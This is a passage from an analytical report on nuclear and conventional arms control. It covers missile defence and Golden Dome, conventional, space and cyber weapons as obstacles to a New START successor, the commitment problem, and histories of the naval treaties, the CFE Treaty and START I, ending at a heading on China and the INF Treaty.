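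The weapons that New START did not cover would be a bigger obstacle to a successor treaty. New START could work without limiting Poseidon and Burevestnik because neither was ready before it expired. A ten-year treaty signed in 2027 would run until 2037, and both weapons could be in service for much of that time. American negotiators would have to secure definitions that covered them, or explain to the Senate why they had left them out.

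## How do missile defence, conventional, space and cyber weapons obstruct nuclear limits?

Better definitions could bring Poseidon and Burevestnik under a future treaty, but would not remove Russia's stated reason for building them, which was American missile defence. A government that accepts a cap on its nuclear weapons wants to know how many would survive an attack and reach their targets. Missile defences, precise conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyber attacks can all lower that number even if the other side adds no nuclear warheads. A cap can therefore become unacceptable to one side even while both sides comply with it.

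### How many warheads would arrive?

Let N be the number of warheads a state has, s the share that would survive a first strike, and p the share of surviving warheads that would get through the enemy's defences. The number that would get through is N × s × p.

Suppose a state has 1,550 warheads, the New START ceiling. If 30 percent survive an attack and 80 percent of those get through the enemy's defences, 372 arrive. If survival falls to 20 percent and penetration to 50 percent, only 155 arrive, and the state would need 3,720 warheads to get back to 372. A government that regarded 372 as its minimum could accept a cap of 1,550 under the first set of conditions but not the second.

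A government worries most about missile defence when a rival can also destroy its missiles on the ground. A defence too small to stop a full attack might stop the few missiles left after a first strike.

| Warheads before the attack | Arrive if 30% survive and 80% get through | Arrive if 20% survive and 50% get through | Arrive if 30% survive and the defence stops 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | 372 | 155 | 425 |
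| 600 | 144 | 60 | 140 |
| 200 | 48 | 20 | 20 |

A smaller arsenal loses its ability to deter sooner. Suppose a government believes it needs 100 arriving warheads to deter its rival. When conditions worsen, a state with 1,550 warheads still has 155 left, but a state with 600 drops from 144 to 60. A defence with a fixed stock of interceptors also stops a fixed number of warheads, so it removes a larger share of a small arsenal. If it can stop 40, it removes about 9 percent of the survivors from the largest arsenal in the table and two thirds of those from the smallest.

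China has more than 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles. CISAC judges that either Russia or China could easily overwhelm them today, and that both worry more about what the United States might build later. They have reason to look ahead, because missiles and submarines take years to build and New START lasted fifteen years.

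How many arriving warheads are enough is a matter of judgement. Someone who thinks a few dozen destroyed cities would deter any government will see little difference between 372 and 155. Military planners have usually wanted more, partly because they also target the other side's forces.

### The ABM Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences and their offensive launchers together. The ABM Treaty allowed each side to defend two sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Nearly all missiles would therefore still get through, so neither side had to build more of them to saturate a defence. Each side also wanted to limit the other's weapons, because American officials worried about a growing Soviet ability to deploy defences and Soviet officials worried about the American lead in offensive technology.

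In May 1972 the American delegation explicitly linked missile defence to offensive arms, declaring that the United States might leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides failed to agree on fuller offensive limits within five years. No such limits had entered into force by 1977, but the United States stayed in the treaty. Warheads multiplied in the 1970s although neither side had a serious defence, so missile defence was not the only reason to build them.

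In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Soviet leaders feared that the United States might one day be able to strike first and then block the Soviet Union's weakened retaliation. SDI contributed to the Soviet decision to walk out of the intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) talks that November, though the immediate cause was the arrival of American missiles in Europe. When negotiations resumed in 1985, the two sides discussed intermediate-range missiles, strategic weapons and defences in three parallel groups.

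At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on very deep cuts. The meeting failed because Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. Within months Gorbachev dropped limits on SDI as a condition for a deal on intermediate-range missiles, which made the INF Treaty possible. By then the physicist Andrei Sakharov was arguing in Moscow that SDI would never work against a well-armed opponent and should not hold up reductions. In 1989 the Soviet Union stopped making a strategic treaty conditional on an agreement about defences. It signed START I in 1991, after declaring that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty could be grounds for leaving START I.

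SDI therefore delayed agreements but did not prevent them. The ABM Treaty had other troubles in these years, since the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that the treaty prohibited.

In the 1990s the spread of missiles to North Korea, Iran and Iraq gave the United States a new reason to want a nationwide missile defence, which the ABM Treaty banned. Russia suspected that the United States was using these countries as a pretext to get rid of the treaty. An attempt in 1997 to agree on which defences against shorter-range missiles the treaty allowed did not resolve the dispute. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

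Russia's first response was mild. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and in May 2002 he signed a treaty reducing each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. But the day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II. That treaty had never entered into force, but it would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, which are a cheap way to overwhelm a defence.

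The stronger response came later. *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) argues that the withdrawal gave both Russia and China a powerful incentive to speed up work on weapons that could evade or penetrate defences. Putin presented Russia's new weapons in 2018, but by then Russia had also signed New START, which acknowledged the relationship between offensive and defensive arms in its preamble but left American defences almost entirely unrestricted.

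### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a defence of the United States against missile attack by any country, including Russia and China. The programme, Golden Dome, would combine interceptors on land, at sea and in orbit.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said on 17 September 2026 that the first priority was the narrower goal of defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise attack on a country's leaders. The Pentagon plans to complete a first stage by 2028, mostly by connecting existing systems, and a second by 2035 with new technologies such as directed energy.

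The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system that fully carried out Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein's estimate is $185 billion over 10 years. The estimates cover different periods and probably different systems, and outsiders cannot reconcile them because the Pentagon refused the budget office's requests for briefings.

The orbital interceptors are at an early stage. By August 2026 twelve contractors had passed ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Funding is also uncertain, and the programme's leader appealed publicly for help in August (Novelly (2026), *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). The administration had asked for about $17 billion through a separate budget bill that Senate leaders doubted would pass. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee instead put $9.4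 billion for these projects into the regular defence bill. The Republican-led committee warned that relying on the separate bill "threatens" the programme's success (Lawrence (2026), *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said work was continuing with money already committed (DefenseScoop (2026), *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

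A defence limited to the first goal would hardly change how many Russian warheads could get through. The second stage might, especially if it includes interceptors in orbit. Those interceptors would attack a missile while its engines were burning, before it released its warheads, so a single success against a Sarmat could remove ten warheads. Russian officials considering a ten-year treaty in 2027 would have to plan for both stages, even if Congress later cancelled the second.

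Lamb and Grego think an effective defence against long-range missiles is out of reach for the foreseeable future, but that trying to build one will still be dangerous because rivals respond to what a defence might become as well as to what it can do now. A huge budget and an ambitious goal would lead them to add warheads and develop gliders, ways to attack the defence itself, and weapons that travel part of the way in orbit. Lamb and Grego also fear that interceptors designed to hit missiles in their first minutes of flight would leave so little time for decisions that both sides would rely more on automation in a crisis.

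Moscow and Beijing have jointly condemned Golden Dome as a threat to strategic stability, and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, expects both to raise it in any negotiation (Averre (2026), in *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*). In August 2026 Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said the programme included offensive strike capabilities, according to RIA Novosti. Yet the declaration that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents issued in Shenzhen in November did not mention missile defence or space. Its full text has only four short points, including one on fuel supplies and one on the International Criminal Court (China Military's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)). Putin acknowledged afterwards that it set no ambitious goals (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented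 summit* (2026)), so the three governments may simply have kept to what they could easily agree on.

The ABM Treaty showed that limits on missile defences are technically possible, and the obstacle is mostly American policy. In its 2019 Missile Defense Review, the Pentagon refused any limit on defences against "rogue" states, and Trump has since widened the goal to defending against all missile threats. CISAC suggests that he would probably have to discuss the scale, pace and interceptor types of Golden Dome to interest Russia and China in talks.

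*Revamping Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2020) proposes a more modest measure for the American interceptors in Europe, which the United States deployed to defend against Iranian missiles. Russia would send a ship to watch two test flights near Hawaii and measure each interceptor's burnout speed, which is its speed when the motors cut off. The faster an interceptor flies, the better its chance of catching an intercontinental missile. The United States would also give notice before sending any new type faster than 3 kilometres per second to Europe. American critics would probably object to revealing these speeds, but Acton and colleagues argue that knowing them would not help anyone defeat the interceptors. The plan would be only a political commitment, whereas Russia has demanded legally binding guarantees.

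### Conventional missiles

Accurate conventional missiles could reduce the share of a country's nuclear weapons that survives an attack. They could destroy nuclear missiles, submarines in port or command posts, and a president might find such an attack easier to order than a nuclear one. According to Acton and colleagues, Russia believes that the United States is combining these missiles with missile defences to undermine Russia's nuclear deterrent. The conventional missiles are also one reason Russia refuses to limit its shorter-range nuclear weapons.

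New START counted conventional warheads on ballistic missiles, but it did not cover cruise missiles on ships and submarines, which are much harder to limit. The same tubes on an American warship can hold cruise missiles, air-defence missiles or missile-defence interceptors, and a cruise missile may carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Inspectors who opened the tubes would learn how the ship was armed.

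The United States also buys these missiles for wars that have nothing to do with Russia's nuclear forces. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November bill would spend $40.6 billion on new multiyear contracts for nine munitions, including the Tomahawk cruise missile. A cap low enough to reassure Russia could leave the United States short of missiles for a war elsewhere. Such a cap would also be hard to administer, because stocks fall in wartime and rise as factories replace what the navy has fired.

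The political commitments made alongside START I are a partial precedent. Each side pledged to deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea and to declare its planned numbers every year. The commitments did not provide for inspections or cover conventional missiles.

Acton and colleagues consider limits on sea-launched cruise missiles unworkable in a successor to New START and propose a data exchange instead. Twice a year, Russia and the United States would confidentially declare how many nuclear cruise missiles, conventional cruise missiles and conventional glide missiles they had deployed at sea. The totals would not show what any one ship was carrying, but they would help reduce the risk that each side builds more because it overestimates the other's stock. The exchange would not reduce the threat to Russia's silos, and a government that expected to be deceived would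 gain little from figures it could not check.

### Satellites and weapons in orbit

Nuclear forces depend on satellites to detect launches and carry orders. An attack on them could leave a government unsure whether missiles were coming, or unable to respond in time. Many of these satellites also support conventional forces, so an enemy that attacked one to win a conventional battle might appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. Acton and colleagues call this mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear systems "entanglement" and regard it as a growing source of accidental escalation.

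Space weapons are also tied to missile defence. An interceptor in orbit could probably attack a satellite, and anti-satellite weapons are an obvious way to counter orbiting interceptors. Even a rival that could count every object in orbit might not know which ones were armed. The same problem put a comprehensive ban out of reach in the 1970s.

The competition became more open in 2026. In September the United States acknowledged that it had weapons in orbit (Baptista, *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race*, 2026). China's foreign ministry urged it to stop its military build-up in space (Xinhua, *China urges U.S. to stop expanding military build-up in outer space*, 2026). At the United Nations in October, the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov described Golden Dome as a plan to put strike weapons in space in the near future, according to RIA Novosti. On 2 December Reuters, citing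 four anonymous sources, reported that China had tested a space weapon in October. *China urges countries to oppose weaponization of outer space* (Global Times, 2026) mentions analysts who saw the test as a response to the American announcement.

In 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty that would ban placing weapons in space, and they revised it in 2014. The draft contained no means of verification and did not cover missiles fired at satellites from the ground, which both countries have developed. The United States rejected it. In 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of these missiles and invited others to do the same. This promise is easy to check because anyone with good radar can see the debris from a test. But it covers only destructive tests of one kind of weapon, and China and Russia voted against the United Nations resolution supporting it.

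A less ambitious measure is for countries to notify each other of launches. The United States and Russia still observe a 1988 agreement to announce launches of strategic ballistic missiles, and Russia and China have a similar one. Acton and colleagues propose a single arrangement for all three countries that would also cover space launches and tests of glide missiles. It would not limit any weapon, but it would make a government less likely to mistake a test for an attack. This matters more as China builds a warning system that could let it launch before incoming warheads arrived.

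### Cyber attacks

A cyber attack on command or warning systems could stop a state from using its surviving weapons. Suppose the launch order in the first example has a 90 percent chance of getting through. The average number of warheads arriving falls only from 372 to 335, but there is a one in ten chance that none arrive. Doubling the arsenal would not change that chance. A government might instead let commanders launch without a central order, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, but both make an accidental war more likely. It might also keep several kinds of nuclear weapon with separate communications, which would make a low cap harder to accept.

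Cyber weapons are the hardest of these to count or inspect. They consist of code, access and knowledge of flaws in someone else's system. A state cannot show one to an inspector without telling the target what to repair. The target also cannot open its command networks to prove they are secure, because inspectors would learn how to attack them. The transparency–security trade-off therefore makes cooperative monitoring almost impossible.

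If states promised not to break into each other's nuclear command networks, they wouldn't have to count anything, but the promise would be hard to enforce. Spying on a network and preparing to sabotage it begin with the same intrusion, and a state that discovered an intrusion might not know who was responsible. The measures that the United States and Russia agreed on in 2013 only improved communication. The two countries arranged to pass messages about serious cyber incidents through their existing channel for missile notifications, set up a direct voice line between the White House and the Kremlin, and had their computer emergency teams exchange information.

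### Are these objections sincere?

Supporters of missile defence have a good case that existing systems do not threaten Russia. Forty-four interceptors cannot stop hundreds of warheads, and the United States would face a real danger from North Korea whatever treaties it signed with Moscow. Gorbachev's decision to drop his condition on SDI suggests that complaints about defences can be partly a bargaining position. In September 2025, eight months after Trump ordered the programme that became Golden Dome, Putin still offered to keep New START's limits for another year, though he warned that interceptors in space could undermine the offer.

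The weapons states build are better evidence of their concern about missile defence than what they say in negotiations. The American MIRV programme is particularly strong evidence, because the United States was reacting to Soviet defences that were also limited and leaky, and the officials who approved it had no need to impress Moscow. Russia has since spent heavily on a nuclear torpedo and a cruise missile of almost unlimited range. Both are slow and awkward ways to deliver a warhead, and their main advantage over an ordinary ICBM is that they avoid defences designed against ballistic missiles.

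That evidence is not conclusive for Russia, because the idea of a giant nuclear torpedo is older than American missile defence, and weapons designers welcome a threat that justifies their projects. China's build-up also has several possible causes. Its silos and launchers would be vulnerable to American nuclear and conventional missiles even if the United States had no missile defences.

Russia could complain about missile defence for two decades and still sign New START partly because its 1,550 deployed warheads far outnumbered the 44 interceptors. That margin would shrink under a treaty with much lower limits, or if the United States put large numbers of interceptors into orbit. China has a smaller margin to begin with. Missile defence is therefore likely to be a bigger obstacle to deep cuts, or to a cap that includes China, than it was to New START, which expired in 2026.

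## Why does a shift in power weaken an agreement?

Most arms control limits reflect the parties' relative strength when they sign. Afterwards, economies grow, governments rearm and alliances break up. These shifts in power change what each state could obtain without a treaty, while the limits stay the same.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a peaceful settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) identifies the commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fail to reach such a settlement.

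Suppose one state is growing stronger and its rival knows it. The rising state wants to avoid a war while it is still weak, so it promises not to ask for more later. No court can hold it to that promise. Once it is stronger, it will be able to demand more, and the declining state will have to concede or fight on worse terms. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight at once because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack or doubt its rival's motives.

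Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. Russian leaders might have liked to promise Austria and Germany not to push too hard in the Balkans once Russia grew stronger. But everyone could see that Russia would press its advantage, so the promise was not worth proposing.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift has to be. Let d be the share of the disputed goods that a war would destroy, and Δ the rise in the growing state's chance of winning. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state does better to fight now when

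Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose a war would destroy 10 percent of what is in dispute, and the rising state has a 40 percent chance of winning today. By fighting now, the declining state can expect 60 percent of what survives, or 54 percent of the original. If its rival's chance then rises to 45 percent, the rival will demand the 40.5 percent it could expect from a war. This leaves the declining state 59.5 percent, so waiting is better. If the chance instead rises to 60 percent, waiting leaves only 46 percent, so the declining state fights now. It does so whenever the chance will rise by more than about 11 percentage points in one step. The same 20-point rise spread over many years could pass peacefully, because at each step the two sides would save more by avoiding war than the declining state would lose by waiting.

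Leaving a treaty is less drastic than starting a war, but a shift in power creates the same commitment problem. A rising state can promise to respect the old ratio of forces, and its rival can offer a better ratio to keep it in the treaty, but neither state can guarantee that the new ratio will hold once power shifts again. The weapons a state gains in one negotiation also strengthen its bargaining position in the next, much as strategic territory does in Fearon's and Powell's models.

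According to Fearon, a rising state may limit the sources of its new strength to avoid provoking an attack. An arms treaty can limit these sources only in part, because it usually covers ships or missiles but not the industry that could build more.

### A fixed ratio and a changing outside option

Suppose a treaty allows two states to hold arms in the ratio 3:5, and each state's influence equals its share of the total. The weaker state has 3/8 of the influence, or 37.5 percent. It might gain influence outside the treaty, but it would have to pay for an arms race, and the expense would hurt it as much as losing 5 percentage points of influence. The ratios below are those it expects after its rival has responded.

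| Ratio it could reach outside the treaty | Its share | Gain over the treaty, in points | Gain after the cost of racing | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2:5 | 39.0% | 1.5 | −3.5 | Stays |
| 3.7:5 | 42.5% | 5.0 | 0 | Could do either |
| 4:5 | 44.4% | 6.9 | 1.9 | Leaves |
| 5:5 | 50.0% | 12.5 | 7.5 | Leaves |

The treaty can survive some growth in the weaker state's power because an arms race is expensive. It becomes fragile only when what that state could get without the treaty has improved by more than a race would cost. A cheaper way of building weapons would weaken the treaty as faster growth would, because it would lower the cost of a race.

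A state that could reach 4:5 need not leave the treaty. After the cost of the race, it would have the equivalent of 39.4 percent, so a revised ratio of about 3.3:5 would be enough to keep it in. If racing also costs the stronger state 5 points, it would have 50.6 percent outside the treaty and should prefer the revised ratio, which leaves it about 60 percent. But if the stronger state expects the weaker one to keep growing and demand further concessions, it may refuse even a small one, especially if building quickly now could preserve its lead.

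The example is greatly simplified. Real governments disagree about what a race would produce, and arms near a disputed area matter more than arms elsewhere. The stronger state can also become the dissatisfied one. If the weaker state could reach a ratio of only 2:5 in a race, the stronger would have 71.4 percent, or 66.4 after its costs, compared with 62.5 under the treaty.

Schofield (2000) argues in *Arms control failure and the balance of power* that arms control copes badly with shifts in power because it depends on predictability. States restrain a dangerous power partly by arming and finding allies, and that power holds back because it does not know who will join against it. Arms control requires the opposite, since states cooperate more easily when each can predict what the others will do. Governments that start to rely on a treaty to regulate their relations may fail to build up against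 a growing threat, so even a treaty that everyone observes could make war more likely. In Schofield's view, the balance of power contributes more to peace when there are several great powers, and arms control matters more when there are two.

### The naval treaties, 1922–1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had five parties and fixed their ratios in tons of displacement. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these totals:

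| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Capital ships were battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the parties agreed not to start building any for ten years. Japan had 60 percent of the American total in both classes.

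The treaty's freeze on Pacific bases gave Japan a stronger position in its own waters than the ratio alone did. Japan still balked at the ratio during the talks, as did Britain, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in accepting it because the treaty would also make the Americans reduce their fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

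The treaty's main gap concerned cruisers. It limited all other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but not their number, so navies began competing to build large cruisers up to those limits. A 1927 conference in Geneva tried to cap the numbers and failed. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. According to Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982), relations between the two countries reached a low point afterwards.

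The London treaty of 1930 closed most of this gap by limiting the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy did not accept these limits. Japan received about 60 percent of the American tonnage in cruisers with 8-inch guns, 70 percent in smaller cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. The parties also gave up their right to start replacement capital ships between 1931 and 1936, according to the treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

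The new rules still let navies build new types of warship. In July 1933 the United States funded 32 warships, including four 10,000-ton cruisers with 6-inch guns, a type that the treaty allowed but no country had built. Japan's largest cruisers with 6-inch guns displaced 8,500 tons. The British Admiralty predicted that Japan would respond and that Britain would then have to follow. Britain asked the United States to make the ships smaller. When the Americans refused, Britain enlarged its next cruisers to 8,900 tons.

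By the end of 1933 Japan was only 600 tons below its construction limit under the London treaty, while the United States was 157,280 tons below its own. Hall writes that Japan had reached effective parity by 1934 just by building what the treaties allowed. In March 1934 President Roosevelt signed the Vinson–Trammell Act, which authorised 102 ships to bring the US Navy up to treaty strength by 1942 but did not provide the money. Japan could not match this programme without exceeding its treaty limits.

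On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. Notice by one party ended the treaty for all of them, so it lapsed at the end of 1936.

In the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935, Britain let Germany, another rising power, build a fleet up to 35 percent of the size of the British fleet, far more than the Treaty of Versailles had allowed. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, suggests that Britain accepted this relative loss because it expected little effect on its overall security. But Germany could not credibly promise to stop at 35 percent, and Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

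Giving Japan better terms would have been harder. In March 1934 the head of the Royal Navy, Admiral Chatfield, proposed that Britain match the combined fleets of Japan and the strongest European naval power. A Japanese fleet at 60 percent of the British one and a German fleet at 35 percent would together equal 95 percent of it. If Japan had reached parity, the total would have been 135 percent. Britain could perhaps have tolerated a stronger Japan or a stronger Germany, but it could not concede to both and keep to Chatfield's standard.

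At the second London conference, Japan demanded the same upper limit for all the main navies and walked out in January 1936 when the others refused. In March the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty without ratios. It limited the size and guns of individual ships and required the parties to announce their building plans in advance. Even those limits loosened because Japan would not observe them. In 1937 the maximum gun size for a battleship returned from 14 inches to 16, and the next year the maximum displacement rose from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Britain denounced what was left of the naval treaties when war broke out in September 1939.

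### What made Japan leave?

New ship designs had strained the naval treaties since the 1920s but probably did not end them. Competition over cruisers caused the most diplomatic trouble in 1927, and the three largest navies settled much of it in 1930. A better definition of a cruiser would not have met any of Japan's objections in 1934. Technology contributed mainly by making it costly to stay within the limits, since each navy's new type of ship led the others to build a match for it.

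Shifting power explains more, because Japan had nearly caught up with the US navy, which was supposed to be much larger, and expected to fall behind again as the United States built all the ships it was allowed. Japanese naval leaders also had a security reason to object. The US navy secretary, Claude Swanson, said that the fleet must be strong enough to protect all American overseas possessions, and any fleet that could defend the Philippines could also attack Japan.

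But Japan's outside option was worse than its recent gains suggested. It had caught up because Congress had not funded new ships, and American industry could build far more than Japan's if Congress did. Maiolo notes in *What was the Relationship between Military Power and International Order* that, according to interwar studies, only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had the industry, food and raw materials to wage a long total war. If so, a prolonged race might well have left Japan with less than 60 percent. Katō Tomosaburō had used much the same reasoning to justify the treaty in 1922. A planner in 1934 could still have bet that Congress would keep underfunding the navy, as it had for a decade, but the bet was risky.

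Status helps explain why Japan came to demand naval parity with the United States. At the Geneva disarmament conference in 1932, Japan proposed American-to-Japanese ratios of 11:8 in battleships and 12:10 in heavy cruisers, with equality in other classes. The 11:8 ratio would have raised Japan's battleship strength from 60 to 73 percent of America's. A year later Admiral Katō Kanji, who led the opponents of naval limits, wrote that equality of armaments was "the prerogative of every independent nation". Another senior admiral told the American naval attaché that Japan would demand parity at the next conference and go home if refused. Negotiators can settle on a figure between 60 and 73 percent, but compromise is much harder with a government that regards any inequality as an insult.

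Japan's demand had grown much faster than its fleet, which suggests that domestic politics played a part. During 1933 the navy forced senior officers who had supported the London treaty into early retirement. New staff regulations gave the naval chief of staff full responsibility for the size and composition of the fleet, so the cabinet could no longer overrule the navy as it had in 1930. Maiolo traces much of the wider political change to the Great Depression. Prime Minister Hamaguchi's government tied the yen to gold in January 1930 and then signed the London treaty, just as the world economy was collapsing. This timing discredited cooperation with the Western powers and helped prepare the way for the army's seizure of Manchuria in September 1931.

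Changing naval strength probably gave Japan a grievance, and a change in who controlled the navy turned that grievance into a demand no other party could accept. A cabinet like Hamaguchi's might have bargained over a ratio of 65 or 70 percent, but the agreement might not have lasted, given Japan's expansion in China and the American building programme.

The American case also counts against part of Schofield's argument. The treaties did not stop the United States from building ships to counter a growing Japan, because it had more than 150,000 tons of unused allowance. Maiolo goes further, arguing that France, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all armed early enough and with sufficient resources in the 1930s. If he is right, arms control did not leave them fatally unprepared, although he also thinks that winning the arms race did not prevent the war.

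### The CFE Treaty

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe makes it easier to separate the effect of shifting power from that of new technology, because the weapons it limited changed much less than the states that owned them. The sixteen members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it in November 1990. It allowed each group up to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. It also set limits for particular zones, including the northern and southern flanks, to prevent either side from massing forces for a surprise attack.

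The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, before the treaty entered into force, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. The new states divided the Soviet allowance among themselves in May 1992, and Russia was allowed 6,400 tanks. The treaty's limits still applied to two groups of states, although these no longer corresponded to two alliances.

The effect became clear as NATO expanded. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999, and Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria in 2004. Together these former Soviet allies were allowed 6,850 tanks, which still counted towards the eastern group's ceiling. Adding these to NATO's original 20,000 gives 26,850, more than four times Russia's 6,400. Moscow had signed a treaty that gave its side 50 percent of the permitted tanks, but by 2004 it had 19 percent of the combined Russian and NATO allowance, even though nobody had exceeded a limit. NATO's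 actual holdings were well below its allowance, so the figures overstate the military threat, but they show how far the balance had moved from the one agreed in 1990.

The parties tried to repair the treaty. In 1996 they eased the flank limits, which Russia found too tight while fighting in Chechnya. In November 1999 they signed an adapted treaty that replaced the two group totals with a ceiling for each country's own forces and another for all forces on its territory. A country could then change alliances without making the limits obsolete.

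The adapted treaty never entered into force. At the same summit, Russia had committed to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova, and the NATO members refused to ratify the treaty until it did. Russia ratified in 2004 and regarded the condition as an excuse. The NATO members replied that a treaty on where forces could be stationed meant little if Russia could keep troops in a country that wanted them gone. All thirty parties had agreed to the new limits, so the limits were not the obstacle.

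Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in December 2007 and stopped exchanging data and accepting inspections. By then its economy had recovered and it could afford to rebuild its forces. Suspension also left it freer to move troops near the Caucasus, and the danger of provoking an arms race seemed small because the NATO countries were still cutting their own armies. Acting without the treaty had become both more useful to Russia and less risky. The other parties kept applying the treaty among themselves, but in 2011 the United States and its allies stopped carrying out their obligations towards Russia. Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, and the NATO members that belonged to the treaty responded by suspending it.

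Lippert argues that Russia repeatedly tried to use conventional arms control to contain NATO's growing military strength, and that Putin decided to invade Ukraine after the alliance refused his terms. This fits the commitment problem, in which a state that expects to grow relatively weaker may prefer to fight early. But a government that already intended to invade would also have reason to make demands it expected NATO to reject, so the evidence does not establish that the commitment problem explains the invasion. Lippert himself calls the invasion a war of choice for Russia.

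Lippert still counts the CFE Treaty as a partial success, because it was meant to prevent a surprise attack between the two alliances and none happened. The end of the Cold War made such an attack unlikely anyway. But the treaty led to the destruction of tens of thousands of weapons, and its inspections continued for years after one of the alliances had disappeared.

### When can the parties renegotiate?

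An agreement can survive a large shift in power, as START I did. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in July 1991 and ceased to exist five months later, leaving more than 3,000 strategic warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In May 1992 those three countries and Russia signed a protocol that made them all parties to the treaty, and the three promised to give up their nuclear weapons. START I entered into force in December 1994, and by the end of 1996 the warheads were in Russia.

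The direction of the shift helped sustain cooperation, because Russia had become poorer and would have done worse without an agreement than before. The United States could have won a larger share of the world's nuclear weapons by racing, but it already had more than it needed and cared more about keeping Soviet warheads under control. It could also pay for cooperation, and it gave the successor states money to dismantle weapons. As the stronger party, the United States did later leave a different agreement, withdrawing from the ABM Treaty in 2002, when Russia was too weak to do it much harm in response.

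The naval treaties also accommodated a shift in power successfully. Britain had been the leading naval power for a century, but by 1913 it produced only a quarter as much steel as the United States. Hall concludes that the treaties let Britain give up naval supremacy to the Americans with very little friction, under the name of parity. The change took decades, and Britain gradually stopped treating the United States as a possible enemy. Chatfield's 1934 paper left the American fleet out of its standard for British naval building.

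Friendlier relations could explain both successes. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation, argues, citing the strategist Colin Gray, that arms control moves forward only after political hostility has eased. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* similarly attributes the relative ease of strategic agreements after the Soviet collapse to the end of the ideological rivalry. The two successes therefore cannot show whether the parties would have adjusted the terms if they had still been enemies.

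SALT I suggests that hostile states can sometimes adapt a treaty to a shift in power, since the 1972 freeze accepted launchers that the Soviet Union had built after rejecting an American offer of a freeze in 1964. This is easier when the shift is largely over than when it is still under way, because the stronger side has less reason to fear that its first concession will lead to a second.

Renegotiation therefore has the best chance when both sides roughly agree on how far power has shifted, new terms would leave each of them better off than an arms race would, and the side that gives ground does not expect another large demand soon. Even then, linking the new terms to a separate dispute can block them, as the dispute over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova did with the adapted CFE Treaty. A government that insists on equality can also block them.

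A right to reopen the terms does not ensure that an agreement survives a shift in power. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any party call a conference if a change of circumstances affected its naval security, and it provided for another conference to consider technical developments. Japan attended the naval conferences of 1930 and 1935, but before the second it gave notice that it would end the treaty.

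## Did China's rise make two-party treaties obsolete?

Japan had signed the treaties that its growing navy upset, but China never joined the INF Treaty. From 1988, that treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. China remained free to build any number of them and eventually built the largest such force in the world.

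### The missiles outside the treaty

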